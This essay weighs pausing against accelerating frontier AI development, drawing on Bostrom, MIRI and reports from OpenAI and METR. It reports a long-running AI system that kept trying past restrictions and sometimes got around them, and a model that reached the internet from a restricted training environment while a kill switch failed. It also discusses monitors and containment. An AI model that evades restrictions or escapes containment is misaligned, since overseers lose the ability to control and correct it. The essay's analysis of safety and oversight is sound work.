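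Faster progress improves the chance of long-term survival only if later levels of technology are safer. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard could fall because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Even then, the gain from speed can be small. In their numerical example, a sudden leap equivalent to ten years of progress raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 percent to just under 66 percent.

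The argument is much weaker for what Gan calls step hazard, the risk that comes from advancing to a stronger system. If each new system carries the same risk whenever someone builds it, building faster doesn't change the total risk. It increases the total if building several systems at once is more dangerous than building them one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that stopping altogether is safest when all the risk comes from new development.

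They also assume that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. In their own counterexample, technology grows more dangerous while safety tools and policies improve at a fixed pace, regardless of how fast technology advances. Accelerating technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. This case is a concern if AI safety knowledge comes mostly from theory, small experiments and slow institutional work. If it comes mostly from studying frontier systems, acceleration brings both the knowledge and the danger sooner.

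### Having a system without deploying it

A developer can train a frontier system in isolation without releasing it. It can then let a few researchers use the system, give it to staff for ordinary work, offer it to selected customers, or open it to everyone. Each step exposes more people and computers to the system's failures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

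This matters for the risk allowance because early study may use much less of it than release. Suppose a system carries a hazard of 0.0005 a month while contained for study and 0.005 a month once released. A year of study then uses 0.006 of the allowance. If the researchers learn enough to halve the hazard of release, the developer recovers that amount in less than two and a half months of deployment. But if they could have learned the same things from a small, harmless system, the developer used the 0.006 unnecessarily.

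Bostrom's main scenarios assume that all the danger from AI comes at launch, so the only harm during the pause, while researchers study the finished system, is ordinary deaths. In practice, someone could steal the system during the pause, or it could escape from its test environment. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible. In the scenario in the table, with an initial risk of 20 percent, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the pause from about nine months to under four.

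A developer with competitors may not be able to pause for long. Bostrom regards a voluntary pause by the leading company as relatively attractive, since it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months. That might be enough for the fastest stage of safety research in his scenario, which lasts less than four months, but probably not for the year of fairly fast progress that follows.

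### Developers and advocates of a halt

OpenAI defends iterative deployment: giving a system to a limited group, watching what happens, and widening access as safeguards improve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." Because test conditions never quite match real use, the company wants tests before release, close monitoring afterwards, and the ability to pause or withdraw a system when problems appear. The argument relies on being able to pause or withdraw the system, much as learning from use in Gans's model is most valuable when people can reverse adoption.

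In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team proposes that governments first build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then halt frontier development internationally until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". The team thinks this could take decades of dedicated research. It believes developers have little understanding of how their systems work and no reliable way to control much stronger ones, so continuing is likely to lead to human extinction.

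The team does not present a halt as a complete solution, and lists delayed benefits and difficult implementation among the drawbacks. Bostrom adds that pausing too early may leave people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good. He also warns that it may move the work to secret programmes or less careful countries, and that AI could advance very abruptly after the pause if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime.

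Bostrom and the Berkeley team both want more safety research before the most dangerous step, but they disagree about which step that is. Bostrom thinks it is full deployment, so he would pause once researchers have the finished system to study. The Berkeley team would halt before anyone builds such a system, which makes sense if it would be too dangerous even to study. This proposal also requires that researchers can learn enough without the system. If they can't, they might never become confident enough to end the halt.

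By August 2026, companies had become somewhat more cautious but had not accepted a halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing". OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest systems it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller ones. This suggests that the company expected to learn something useful from the smaller runs.

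### What developers have learned from operation

OpenAI's best example of learning from use is a system it built to work alone for very long periods. In 2026 the company gave some staff monitored access, which revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. Earlier systems usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In other cases, each action looked acceptable by itself, but the whole sequence did something nobody would have approved.

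OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that systems that did better on these tests also behaved better in real use. It trained the system to remember its instructions during long tasks, which the system had done badly before, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the system's work instead of checking one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the system had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

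Researchers could hardly have discovered all this without a frontier system and long, difficult tasks, since the trouble came from a persistence that weaker systems lacked. But they did not need a public release, and perhaps not even ordinary use by staff. One of the main incidents happened while OpenAI was testing the system's ability to do AI research. A longer and better-contained test might have revealed the same persistence, because even a failed attempt to get around a restriction would show it.

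The same is true of much that OpenAI learned in the autumn. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable systems from 20 September to 1 October because one of them had gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed.

OpenAI now trains its frontier systems without live internet access. If its monitoring detects that a system has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt a system's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The company's strongest systems continually test the containment. A system must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

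Most of these lessons are about computer security. Engineers have long known that an isolated network is safer than a filtered one, and a drill can show whether an emergency stop works. OpenAI could therefore have adopted several of the new safeguards earlier, at little or no risk. The particular weakness was harder to find. The company had spent part of August strengthening its research environments and attacking them to look for flaws, and the escape still happened a month later. Capable systems may find gaps that human testers overlook, which is a good reason to let them test the containment on an isolated network, where a successful attack does not let them out.

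OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A full safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats this as a distant goal because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability, which makes such arguments harder to build for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. If OpenAI is right, evidence from smaller systems will always leave some doubt about the next system.

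### What research on weaker systems can achieve

Safety research on weaker systems should use much less of the risk allowance than research on frontier systems. OpenAI's smaller training runs in August let the company check its safeguards and look for misbehaviour while the largest run was on hold. Once researchers know about a failure in a frontier system, they may also be able to study it in a weaker one. For example, they could test whether older systems forget their instructions during long tasks, and try remedies on those systems.

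It is harder to discover a new failure by studying weak systems. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the behaviour of its long-running system, and earlier systems had usually stopped too soon to show it. Weak systems may therefore be good for developing remedies but poor for discovering which ones the next generation will need. A remedy that works on a weak system may also fail on a much more capable one, so someone has to test it there before relying on it.

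Much depends on how fast this research lowers the risk. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, researchers have 20 years before AGI exists and lower the risk by 10 percent a year. An initial risk of 50 percent falls to about 6 percent by the time AGI exists, and the best pause before launch is then less than four months. Bostrom's planner would still skip those 20 years if it could, and launch at a risk of about 20 percent after a pause of about four years. But a developer with a risk limit of 10 percent would do better to use the 20 years for research, because if it skipped them, it would have to wait about 28 years after building the system for the risk to fall below its limit.

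Researchers can also find out how dangerous a system is without making it safer. Bostrom models this with a planner who does not know the initial risk, which could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Once AGI exists, researchers run a new test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth. In the first table's scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20 percent to 17. In another scenario, good results let the planner launch about two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk. Researchers can run these tests before launch, but only on the finished system, and the tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

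Frontier systems may also be useful as research assistants, as Bostrom expects the finished system to be. A halt would give up help from stronger systems, even if researchers could learn all they needed by studying weaker ones. An AI assistant carries some risk while it works, but less than a public release would, because developers can isolate it and check its results.

### What operation without disaster can establish

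A developer might argue that it has already learned a lot by running its systems for years without a catastrophe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a claim of this kind in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

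METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the systems were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

If a developer's systems have done no great harm because they were too weak to do it, their record is weak evidence of how stronger systems will behave. Further use at the same level of capability would not help much, just as a dog's good behaviour on a lead does not show how it will behave off it. The developer would need evidence about why its systems behave as they do, and it can look for some of that without running them more widely.

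METR found some of this knowledge in documents. Anthropic showed METR examples it had left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had already taken whatever risk lay behind those examples, so letting outsiders examine them added almost nothing to the cumulative hazard.

OpenAI has begun to allow similar scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company to assess its systems' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Sharing what developers already know in this way is one of the most efficient ways to learn, because several companies can then learn from each incident instead of just one.

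Developers could also use their records to find out how often they need a frontier system. After each incident, they could give the same task to smaller and older systems in tighter containment and see whether those systems fail in the same way. OpenAI made one such comparison with its long-running system and found that earlier systems gave up on the part of the task that required getting around a restriction. Researchers who had studied only those earlier systems would have had little sign of the problem. If most failures were like this one, the case for building the next system and studying it under containment would be stronger. If most also appeared in older or smaller systems, developers could learn more before building the next one.
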